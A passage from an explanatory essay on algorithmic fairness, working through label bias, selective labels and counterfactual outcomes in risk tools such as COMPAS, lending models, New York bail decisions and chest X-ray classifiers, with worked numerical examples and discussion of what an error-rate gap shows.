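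This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are a by-product of different base rates. Those base rates are rates of rearrest. If white and Black defendants reoffended equally often, about 12 per cent of the white defendants in the data would have reoffended without being rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues find that under most assumptions about which of them COMPAS flagged, the gaps in error rates would be larger than the recorded ones. Different base rates could not explain those gaps, because the true base rates would be equal.

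The size of the possible error depends on how much reoffending goes undetected. If 12 per cent of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, on top of the 39 per cent whom police rearrested, the paper's formulas imply that COMPAS flagged between 40 and 63 per cent of all white reoffenders. If only 1 per cent did, the range narrows to between 51 and 53 per cent, close to the measured 52.

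Conclusions about calibration can be more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of whether defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in both races. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10, where the races' rearrest rates already differed most, had reoffended without being rearrested. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden in this way, it would take 30 hidden white reoffenders to make COMPAS fail.

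The same method can make a tool look better. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Police rearrested 13,552 of the 31,607 white offenders in the data. If another 1,001 reoffended without being rearrested, or 6.9 per cent of all the white reoffenders, they could account for the whole apparent overestimate. Both results assume that the hidden reoffenders have the scores that would change the finding most. They show that small errors could overturn a finding about calibration, but not that such errors did so or that a true positive rate is equally sensitive.

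### What biased records do to a new system

Obermeyer's and Fogliato's teams studied records whose errors they had not created. Later experiments added errors on purpose, so that the researchers could compare the results with the original labels. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, took seven datasets and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data, repeating each experiment ten times. The table shows the gap in true positive rates for five of their comparisons:

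| Outcome and disadvantaged group | No outcomes changed | 20% changed | All changed | How well other data reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumour or other skin condition, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
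| Employment, people who are not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The last column shows how well a model can predict a person's group from the remaining data, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). This largely explains the pattern. A model that can identify the disadvantaged group learns to give that group fewer positive predictions. Otherwise, it gives everyone fewer positive predictions, so the gap grows less. In the last two rows, no change in the gap was statistically significant. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing the features most closely connected with the group weakened the effect.

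Training on more data did not necessarily help. In a comparison of married people with unmarried and divorced people, changing a fifth of the second group's positive outcomes produced a gap of 0.43. Leaving that group out of the training data reduced the gap by 0.13.

These errors were random. Random errors don't bias the measured true positive rate of a system whose decisions are already fixed, but here they changed what the system learned. Ceccon and colleagues warn that developers are likely to miss label bias if their test data have the same errors as their training data. The true positive rate is partly an exception, because if a fifth of the positive test outcomes were also wrong at random, the remaining four fifths would still show the gap. The warning applies fully when the errors are related to the decisions, as they were with medical costs.

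Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to detect label bias without accurate test data, by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases within each group and between the groups. Their measure rose in nearly all the datasets as they added errors, but it barely moved for COMPAS. They accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased records from real differences between groups.

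### Whether the criterion preserves bias

In 2021 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that equal opportunity and similar criteria are "bias preserving" because a system that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly always satisfies them. Hardt, Price and Srebro had considered this an advantage of their criterion. But if the records are biased, a perfect predictor reproduces the bias and still satisfies the criterion.

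Software that reproduced the firm's managers' ratings exactly would have a measured true positive rate of 1 in both groups, but it would recommend all 100 good workers in A and only 50 of the 100 in B. The real gap in true positive rates would be 50 percentage points, compared with 30 for the original software. Demographic parity would rule this software out, because it would recommend half of the 200 employees in A and a quarter of the 200 in B. Wachter and colleagues call criteria like demographic parity "bias transforming" and argue that they fit the aims of European Union non-discrimination law better, because the law is meant to change existing inequalities and not just avoid adding to them.

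Their criticism also applies to accurate records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the point that a bank may compound an earlier injustice by refusing loans to people whom discrimination has left with less wealth. This is an objection to using the true outcome at all.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that a system trained on biased records can sometimes learn the most accurate rule for the real world if it must satisfy equal opportunity.

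Suppose a firm has 300 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and its information divides each group equally into good and poor prospects. In both groups, 80 per cent of the good prospects and 20 per cent of the poor ones are qualified, so the most accurate rule is to approve the good prospects. The firm's records are correct for A, but they show half of B's qualified people, chosen at random, as unqualified:

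| Group B | Good prospects | Poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Really qualified | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded as qualified | 20 | 5 |
| Recorded as unqualified | 30 | 45 |

A system designed to match these records as closely as possible will refuse everyone in B, because that contradicts the records for 25 people, whereas approving the good prospects contradicts them for 35. But refusing everyone actually leads to 50 mistakes, compared with only 20 from approving the good prospects.

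Now the firm requires equal true positive rates in its records. Approving the good prospects meets this requirement, because it approves 80 per cent of those recorded as qualified in each group (120 of 150 in A and 20 of 25 in B). A system that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A. That would avoid ten apparent mistakes in B but add 90 in A, so the system makes fewer apparent mistakes by approving the good prospects in both groups. The firm therefore gets the most accurate rule without knowing which records are wrong.

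Equalized odds would prevent this because the best rule appears to have unequal false positive rates. Among people recorded as unqualified, it approves 30 of 150 in A and 30 of 75 in B. Blum and Stangl also say that demographic parity fails, but this is true only for some kinds of bias. If half of B's qualified people are missing from the data, the best rule may approve half of A and a third of the remaining members of B. If the firm only mislabels people, the best rule's approval rates don't change, so demographic parity would also work in the example.

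Blum and Stangl's theorem covers data in which people are missing as well as mislabelled. Let *r* be B's share of the population and *e* the error rate of the best rule. Let *k* and *m* be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the data, and *v* the share of the remaining qualified people whom the data mislabel. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if:

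(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)*k*(1 − 2*v*) − *em*] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)*m* − *ek*(1 − 2*v*)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule beats refusing everybody, and the second ensures that it beats approving everybody. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 0.65. If B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold for any amount of bias of this kind, short of removing or mislabelling everyone.

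A simpler remedy is to give more weight to each person in B recorded as qualified, until the share of qualified people matches A's. This works in the example, where each such person would count three times, but it can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled. Suppose 50 of 200 people in each group are qualified. If two thirds of B's unqualified people are missing and half of its qualified people are mislabelled, B's data contain 100 people, 25 of them recorded as qualified. The share is a quarter in both groups, so the data appear to need no correction.

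The theorem depends on strong assumptions, and Blum and Stangl call the model stylised. The two groups must have the same base rate, and the best rule must be equally accurate in both, with its errors spread evenly. The records for A must be correct, and the errors for B must be random among people with the same true outcome. There must be enough data that chance variation doesn't matter.

Sharma and Deshpande prove that, in this model, equal opportunity recovers the best rule only if both conditions hold. They extend the positive result to cases where the best rule's errors are not spread evenly, and to other populations, provided the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity and would remain best after small changes in the probabilities. They also show that the method can stop working after enough rounds when data pass through the same bias repeatedly, as when each new set of records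 builds on the last.

If the base rates differ, equal opportunity will often rule out the most accurate rule, even with perfect records. Errors in the records that are connected with the decisions cause a different problem. In the firm where managers recognised 50 of B's 100 good workers, the measured rates were already equal, so requiring equality would change nothing. The software would still pass over 40 good workers in B and only ten in A.

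## When the outcome of rejected people is never seen

In the promotion examples, managers rated every employee, including those the software had passed over. A lender has no such record for the people it turns away, but the true positive rate depends on how many of them would have repaid.

### Testing a rule on the people it approved

When the original lender leaves out the people it refused, its true positive rate is 1 in both groups. The same happens to any lender that tests a rule only on the people the rule approved:

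P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, Ŷ=1, A=a) = 1

The gap is therefore always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. A lender that refused all but one of B's repayers would get the same result.

Valdrighi and colleagues show the consequences in a simulation of lending, where a borrower's credit score rises by one point after a repaid loan and falls by one after a default. Three learning algorithms were designed to limit the gap but could measure it only among people they had approved. Their real gaps were between 0.30 and 0.41, no better overall than the 0.38 of an algorithm designed only to maximize profit. When the researchers gave one of the three everyone's true outcome, its gap fell from 0.37 to 0.05.

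The error is harder to spot when a lender tests a new rule on people whom an old rule approved. Suppose the old rule approved 15 of B's 30 repayers, and the new one would approve 12 of those 15 but only three of the other 15. Tested on past borrowers, the new rule has a true positive rate of 12 of 15, or 0.8. Its rate among all B's repayers is 15 of 30, or 0.5. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

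Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the general difficulty in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, and researchers now use that name for it. Labels are recorded outcomes, and they are selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. For example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Judges choose whom to release, so the defendants they release are not a random sample of all defendants.

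### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender can use a model to predict which of the people it refused would have repaid, and then calculate the rate as if the predictions were facts. Valdrighi and colleagues work out what this does to the true positive rate. The lender knows how many repayers it approved, so the numerator is correct. Only the denominator can be wrong, which gives:

measured rate = true rate × (real repayers / apparent repayers)

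Apparent repayers are the approved people who repaid plus the refused people whom the model expects to repay. The following table applies this to the original lender:

| How the lender fills in the outcomes | Refused repayers in A | Refused repayers in B | Measured rate in A | Measured rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 12 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| By assuming that refused people repay as often as approved people | 27 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
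| With a model that is right about A and too pessimistic about B | 12 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In the second row, the lender assumes that the 36 people it refused in A and the 80 it refused in B would have repaid at the same 75 per cent rate as its borrowers. The gap grows from 0.30 to 0.44. In the third row, the model identifies only four of the 15 people in B who were refused but would have repaid, and the gap almost disappears.

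A bad model can also make a gap appear where there is none. After the lender lowered B's threshold to 0.35, it approved 24 of B's 30 repayers, the same share as in A. Only six of the people the lender still refused in B would have repaid. If a model predicted that 18 of them would have, B's measured true positive rate would be 24 of 42, or 0.57, instead of 0.80.

The model's predictions about individuals don't have to be right, because the formula uses only the total number of repayers in each group. Even wrong totals can show whether the rates are equal, as long as both are off by the same proportion. If the model overstates the number of repayers by a quarter in both groups, for example, the measured rates are 0.64 and 0.40. The gap between them is smaller than the true gap, but equal rates would still have come out equal.

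Without a model, the lender can't tell from the records which group has the higher true positive rate. Anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants in each group might have repaid, so A's rate could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1 and B's anywhere from 0.16 to 1.

A lender can estimate how many of the people it refuses would repay by approving some of them. The two-score lender refuses all 80 people in B with a score of 0.3, 24 of whom would repay. Suppose it picks ten of the 80 at random and gives them loans, and three repay. Each of the ten represents eight people, so the lender can estimate that 24 of the 80 would repay, but it loses money on the seven who default.

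Valdrighi and colleagues build an algorithm on this principle. It gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the people it refuses, and it includes an incentive to keep approving some of them. In the lending simulation, it reached a gap of 0.03 without data on the outcomes of refused applicants. Its reward was about 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the profit-seeking algorithm and 1,157 for the algorithm that had data on every outcome. The researchers acknowledge that experimenting in this way may be impossible where decisions have serious consequences.

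The method assumes that everyone it might refuse had some chance of approval in the past. If a bank has never lent to anyone without a permanent address, its data contain no such borrowers to weight more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model's predictions for such people are extrapolations and may be wrong.

It also assumes that nothing outside the records affected both the decision and the outcome. This is reasonable when an algorithm decides using only recorded data, but people usually know more. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and a loan officer who has met them all approves the 50 she trusts. If 45 of those 50 repay, a model will predict that 45 of the other 50 would have repaid too. If the officer is a good judge of character, the real number might be 20.

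*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several existing methods, including some for fairness, assume no such hidden information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a judge sees more than the data record, an analyst can find only a range of possible values. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that selection was as good as random among people with the same records, and that people of every kind had a real chance of selection.

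### Lenient judges in New York

Economists found a way to estimate the missing outcomes in American bail hearings, even though judges see information that isn't in the data. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) defines discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A defendant has misconduct potential if, once released, he would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Release is the good decision here, and defendants without misconduct potential are the qualified ones.

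The measure combines two gaps. If *m* is the share of all defendants with misconduct potential, then:

discrimination = (1 − *m*) × gap among defendants without misconduct potential + *m* × gap among defendants with it

The first gap is the one that equal opportunity is about, while equalized odds requires both to be zero.

Arnold and colleagues started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. After they removed cases that ended at the first hearing and some others, 595,186 cases and 268 judges remained. Judges rotated between courtrooms and shifts, so the assignment of defendants to judges at a given place and time was nearly random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released far more of them than others.

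If one judge released everybody, her cases would show how many defendants of each race have misconduct potential. No judge does, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated. Suppose 30 per cent of released defendants misbehave when judges release 80 per cent of defendants, and 32 per cent when judges release 90 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 34 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent. The researchers did this separately for each race, using a straight line and two kinds of curve. With their preferred curve, they estimated that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants had misconduct potential.

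Once these shares are known, the rest is arithmetic:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and then misbehaved | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Have misconduct potential (estimated) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate without misconduct potential | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate with misconduct potential | 59% | 53% |

For example, 76.7 per cent of white defendants were released, and 20.4 per cent were released and caused trouble, so 56.3 per cent were released and caused none. An estimated 65.4 per cent of all white defendants would have caused no trouble if released. Dividing 56.3 by 65.4 gives a true positive rate of 86 per cent. This calculation doesn't require knowing which of the detained defendants would have behaved.

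The table uses raw averages. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The lowest of their three extrapolations attributed 4.2 points, or 62 per cent of that difference, to discrimination, and the other two attributed 5.4 points. The rest of the difference reflects the difference in misconduct potential. They calculated that judges could close the 4.2-point gap by releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year.

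The result depends on the extrapolation, but not heavily. If white misconduct potential is 34.6 per cent, the Black figure would have to be 51.6 per cent, rather than the estimated 43.6, for discrimination to disappear. Without extrapolating, and using only what is certain about judges with a 90 per cent release rate, the researchers could place discrimination between 4 and 7 percentage points. They also tested the method on a quantity they could check, the misconduct predicted from defendants' records, and the extrapolated averages were close to the real ones. When they allowed each judge's leniency to change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero discrimination.

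The method also assumes that judges may legitimately consider only misconduct, and any bias in arrests affects its estimates. If the police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit crimes, the method overstates Black defendants' misconduct potential and understates discrimination. Results were similar when only missed court dates were counted as misconduct.

Judges who predict risk accurately and apply a single threshold can still produce a racial gap among defendants with equal misconduct potential, so the gap alone does not show that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Arnold and colleagues needed a further model, with stronger assumptions, to separate the causes. With it, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges predict risk accurately but the predictions differ by race.

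### Extending the method to algorithms

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold and colleagues applied the same idea to software. They trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input, and had it recommend release for 73 per cent of all defendants, the same share that judges released. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, the model's release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

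Most of this difference concerned defendants who would have misbehaved. The published estimates imply that the model would have released about 65 per cent of the white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have misbehaved, the gap was only two or three percentage points, and Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from zero. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity could therefore have missed the difference. This matters only if a Black defendant who would misbehave has grounds for complaint when the model recommends release for a similar white defendant.

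The missing outcomes mattered less here than in the lending simulation. When the researchers used only released defendants, their estimate fell by 1.2 points. New York's judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing. The judges had also decided without the new model, so the rate among released defendants was not bound to be 1.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), by the same three economists, goes beyond measuring the gap and presents a way to remove it. They trace discrimination by an algorithm to inputs that differ systematically between groups, even among people with the same potential outcome. For example, defendants who are equally likely to misbehave may have different criminal records because the police watched one group more closely. The economists use the random assignment of judges to estimate these differences,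 then remove them from the inputs. In the New York data, the resulting algorithms eliminated discrimination, as the economists define it, and predicted misconduct more accurately because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

Arnold and colleagues have said they plan to use their methods in lending and child protection. According to the 2021 study, any new setting must have decision makers who are assigned almost at random and outcomes that are observable for at least the people selected. A bank that sends every application through one automated rule doesn't meet the first requirement, because it has no lenient and strict loan officers to compare. It would need to approve some applicants at random instead.

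Researchers outside economics are also working on this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating AI systems with data from the human decisions those systems are meant to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the methods in a criminal justice setting.

### When the decision changes the outcome

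When a lender refuses an applicant, its records don't show whether the applicant would have repaid. In other settings everyone has a recorded outcome, but the decision can change that outcome. A pupil who would have failed may pass because the school gave her a tutor. If needing a tutor is defined as failing, she is counted as not having needed one.

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) shows how this misleads an auditor. In the paper's simulation, a school uses software to decide who gets a tutor. Before the software arrived, 60 per cent of the minority pupils who needed a tutor had one, compared with 40 per cent of the majority pupils. The software satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes because, in both groups, it flags 80 per cent of the pupils who failed and 10 per cent of those who passed.

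Suppose tutoring always works, and take 100 pupils from each group who would fail without it:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tutor and passed | 60 | 40 |
| Had no tutor and failed | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged among those who passed (10%) | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged among those who failed (80%) | 32 | 48 |
| Flagged in total | 38 | 52 |

The true positive rate calculated from the recorded outcomes is 0.8 in both groups, but among pupils who need a tutor, it is 0.38 for the minority and 0.52 for the majority. If the school gives tutors only to the pupils whom the software flags, the share of needy minority pupils with a tutor drops from 60 per cent to 38 per cent. The software has learned not to flag the pupils whom tutoring used to help, and more of them came from the minority. This distortion is smaller when tutoring has a weaker effect, and it vanishes only if tutoring has no effect.

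Mishler and colleagues therefore define need by what would happen without the intervention. Y⁰ is the outcome a person would have with no tutor. Counterfactual equalized odds holds when the software flags the same share of both groups among people with the same Y⁰. Counterfactual equal opportunity requires this only for those who would fail without one. For loans, the usual definition is already counterfactual, because "qualified" means the person would repay if the lender approved the loan. Strictly, the definition should also include the loan's terms, since someone who would repay at 5 per cent interest might default at 20 per cent.

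To meet the criterion, Mishler and colleagues adapt Hardt, Price and Srebro's method of making some decisions at random. First they have to estimate the counterfactual rates. If S is 1 for pupils whom the software flags, and *q* is the probability that a pupil with a given record would fail without a tutor, then within each group:

counterfactual true positive rate = E[S × *q*] / E[*q*]

The formula has the same form as the one for a calibrated score. The analyst estimates *q* from similar pupils who had no tutor. For this to work, some pupils of every kind must go without a tutor, and tutoring one pupil must not affect another's results. Most importantly, among pupils with the same record, the choice of whom to tutor must be unrelated to who would have failed without a tutor.

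The data can't confirm this last assumption. Suppose 100 pupils have the same record and teachers give tutors to 50 of them. Twenty of the other 50 fail, so the analyst concludes that 40 of the 100 would fail without help. But perhaps the teachers had noticed who was struggling, and 40 of the tutored 50 would have failed without tutors. The true number would then be 60, but the school's files would be the same in both cases.

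Equal rates in the software's advice don't guarantee equal rates in the final decisions either. The final rates will be equal if decision-makers use only the advice and other information that, among people with the same Y⁰, is unrelated to both group and the advice. A teacher who overrules the software more often for one group can make the final rates unequal.

### People whom a decision affects in the same way

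Two defendants who would both commit a crime if released may still differ in an important way. Detention might prevent one from offending, while the other would commit a crime even in jail. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that fairness requires treating people alike if the decision would affect them alike. They sort defendants by what each would do under both decisions, and call a judge fair if the detention rate within each type is the same for every group. In their example, each group has 500 defendants:

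| Type | Crime if released | Crime if detained | Share detained | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 20% | 150 | 200 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 80% | 150 | 100 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 50% | 60 | 40 |

The judge satisfies principal fairness, because the share of defendants she detains depends only on their type. But she fails counterfactual equal opportunity. Among the defendants who would commit no crime if released (the safe and backlash types), she releases 150 of 210 in A (71 per cent) and 180 of 240 in B (75 per cent). The rate is lower in A because a larger share of these defendants are backlash types, whom she detains more often than safe types.

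An auditor working from recorded crimes would instead conclude that the judge satisfies equal opportunity. Among defendants with no new crime on record, she released 150 of 250 in A and 180 of 300 in B, which is 60 per cent in each.

Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds agree if nobody can commit a crime in detention. Imai and Jiang report that some detained people in their data did. They also mention loans, where the difference could be large. Suppose the outcome that matters is whether a family is out of debt in five years. One applicant would get out of debt with or without the loan, and another only with it. Both would repay the loan, so equal opportunity puts them in the same class, but the loan matters far more to the second. The comparison also depends on which outcome the analyst chooses, since a judge or lender may be fair with respect to one outcome and unfair with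 respect to another.

The types are even harder to observe than Y⁰, because an analyst can see what a released defendant does but never what he would have done in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes using an experiment to test whether giving judges a risk score makes their decisions fairer. The test compares the largest difference between groups within each type with and without the score. Even with the experiment, the analyst needs further assumptions to work out who belongs to which type.

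Imai and Jiang assume that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. They also assume that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime, which rules out the backlash type. Suppose a court assigned defendants to jail or release at random and found that 40 per cent commit a crime when released and 10 per cent when detained. If there is no backlash type, 10 per cent of defendants are dangerous, 30 per cent preventable and 60 per cent safe. But the same results would appear if 10 per cent were backlash types, 40 per cent preventable, 50 per cent safe and nobody dangerous. The court could not work out which description is correct from data on crimes alone, however much it collected, because it sees only one of the two outcomes for each defendant.

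## What a measured gap is evidence of

If an auditor finds true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.5 for two groups, the gap could come from a harsher threshold for one group, a different spread of risk, thin data or biased records. In the paper that introduced the criterion, Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that in some cases no statistic can distinguish these causes.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

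Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the true outcome, the group, and the score or decision. Equal opportunity, demographic parity, predictive parity and calibration are all oblivious. They construct two populations in which repayment has different causes, but each combination of group, score and outcome is as common in one population as in the other, so an oblivious test must give the same result for both.

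Let *a* be 1 for members of group A and −1 for members of group B, with half the applicants in each group. Let *y* be 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default.

In the first population, 88 per cent of group A would repay and 12 per cent of group B. The lender sees two features. One is a marker of group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which says nothing more about repayment to anyone who knows the group. The other is a record of financial activity, *x*, which equals *y* plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Repayers therefore have the same range of records in both groups, and so do defaulters. A lender who used only *x* would satisfy equalized odds, but the most accurate score also uses the group:

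score = *x* + *a*

Suppose two applicants both have a record of 0.5. The one from A scores 1.5, which means a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and the one from B scores −0.5, which means a 27 per cent chance. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems to be "profiling".

In the second population, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, *w*, and is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*w*)) in both groups. Group A is richer. Wealth in each group follows a mixture of two bell curves. In group A, 88 per cent of people are on a curve centred at 2 and 12 per cent on one centred at 0. In group B, 88 per cent are on a curve centred at −2 and 12 per cent on one centred at 0. The best score is a person's wealth, and also knowing their group would not help the lender predict repayment.

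The statistics match for these reasons:

- The groups are the same size in both populations.
- The scores have the same spread within each group. In the first population, the 88 per cent of A who would repay score 1 + 1 = 2 plus noise, and the 12 per cent who would default score −1 + 1 = 0 plus noise. Those are the two wealth curves for A, and the same sum gives the two curves for B.
- A given score means the same chance of repaying. In the first population, the odds of repaying are e^(2*a*) before the lender sees the record, and a record of *x* multiplies them by e^(2*x*). The result is e^(2(*x* + *a*)), or e^(2 × score), which is the second population's formula with the score in place of wealth.

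An oblivious test can use nothing else. If the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, then in both populations the true positive rate is 0.98 for group A and 0.50 for group B. The score is also calibrated in both populations, so an auditor who checks calibration instead learns no more.

Subtracting *a* from the score closes the gap in both populations. In the first population, only the financial record remains in the score, so the lender no longer uses group membership. In the second, the subtraction makes members of A look poorer than they are and members of B look richer, so the lender begins to judge applicants partly by their group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

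Access to the features does not help an auditor who sees only columns of numbers, because wealth could be the sum of the other two columns. The auditor needs outside knowledge, such as whether people who come into money repay more often. The proof shows that no oblivious test can always separate the profiling lender from the one that looks only at wealth. It does not show how often real cases look alike, because the exact match depends on numbers chosen to produce it.

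### Proof, warning sign or clue

On the strictest reading, fairness requires equal error rates, so a gap proves unfairness. The philosopher Will Fleisher thinks ProPublica's argument about COMPAS makes most sense on this reading, though he argues against the reading itself in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Loi and colleagues give a more careful version, in which fairness requires equal error rates only where the true outcome is what justifies unequal treatment.

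Fleisher objects with a variation on Loi and colleagues' own example of cash payments that keep children in school. In Fleisher's version, the programme deliberately favours Black pupils to redress past wrongs. Its error rates will differ by race, but Fleisher finds it entirely fair. Loi and colleagues could reply that the aim of redress changes what justifies a payment. Fleisher considers such replies ad hoc because each new counterexample requires a finer distinction between contexts. The example will not persuade readers who think affirmative action is unfair, but the case of the lender who looks only at wealth may, because anyone who thinks that lender is fair must give up the necessary condition.

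Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate as a warning sign, because she takes that ratio to indicate how a decision maker weighs the two mistakes. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. A court that used the civil standard for Black defendants and the criminal standard for white ones would be discriminating. An error ratio that differs by race suggests that something similar may be happening.

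For the original lender, the ratio is 2 in group A (0.4 to 0.2) and one seventh in group B (0.07 to 0.5). The lender used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, yet these ratios make it seem to give A the benefit of the doubt and deny it to B. Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court with unchanged standards would produce a very different ratio of errors. She concludes that a disparity creates an obligation to check whether the data are accurate and whether the system would entrench an earlier injustice, but does not itself constitute unfairness.

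Her ratio can also be the same for two groups whose true positive rates differ. This happens, for example, when both kinds of error are twice as common in one group, which the system therefore serves much worse.

Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in different groups, not on the results for those groups. On this view, a measured gap would be a warning of unequal concern. Unequal concern leads to unequal thresholds. A lender who requires a 50 per cent chance of repayment from A and 75 per cent from B weighs one default the same as one good loan in A but three in B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference in error ratios as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which counts unless something explains it away. But even a lender with a single threshold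 can show a lack of concern for B by never bothering to collect useful data about its members.

Fleisher treats a gap as evidence whose weight depends on what else the auditor knows. In the same way, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against their owner, although a guilty person could have worn gloves and an innocent one could have been framed. Some facts cancel the evidence a gap provides. If base rates differ and the situation calls for a calibrated score, an auditor should expect unequal error rates from a fair system, so finding them is not evidence of unfairness. In other cases, stronger evidence that the system is fair outweighs the gap.

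A little arithmetic makes the dependence clear. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that a lender is fair or unfair, and that an unfair lender would produce a gap of 0.3 with probability 0.8:

| What the auditor knows about the groups | Probability of such a gap from a fair lender | Probability that the lender is unfair, given the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very different spreads of risk | 0.6 | 0.57 |
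| Nearly identical spreads of risk | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The gap is certain to appear in both of Hardt and colleagues' populations, so observing it gives the auditor no evidence about which one is real.

This account fits the proof best, but it gives auditors the least guidance. Two honest auditors with different background beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same gap. They may also be asking different questions. Fleisher counts a gap as possible evidence about the wider social system as well as the algorithm, and attributes the different rearrest rates behind COMPAS's errors to injustice. An auditor asked only whether the software is at fault would want to separate evidence about the algorithm from evidence about the social system.

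Fleisher also warns against "news management", which means changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. For example, COMPAS could equalise false positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores, but this would leave Black defendants no better off.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

A dispute in medical imaging shows how hard it is to supply the background knowledge. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used three public collections totalling 707,626 X-ray images to train models to predict whether an image should be labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients whom a model labelled healthy. This rate is one minus the true positive rate for illness, so a gap in underdiagnosis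 is a gap in true positive rates among people who need care.

In the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The collection from the US National Institutes of Health was an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80.

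Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether the models were less accurate overall for these patients. If so, both missed illness and false alarms should have been more common. Instead, the groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms, which the researchers thought consistent only with selective underdiagnosis.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, another of the three collections, the share of women with no finding varied widely:

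| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

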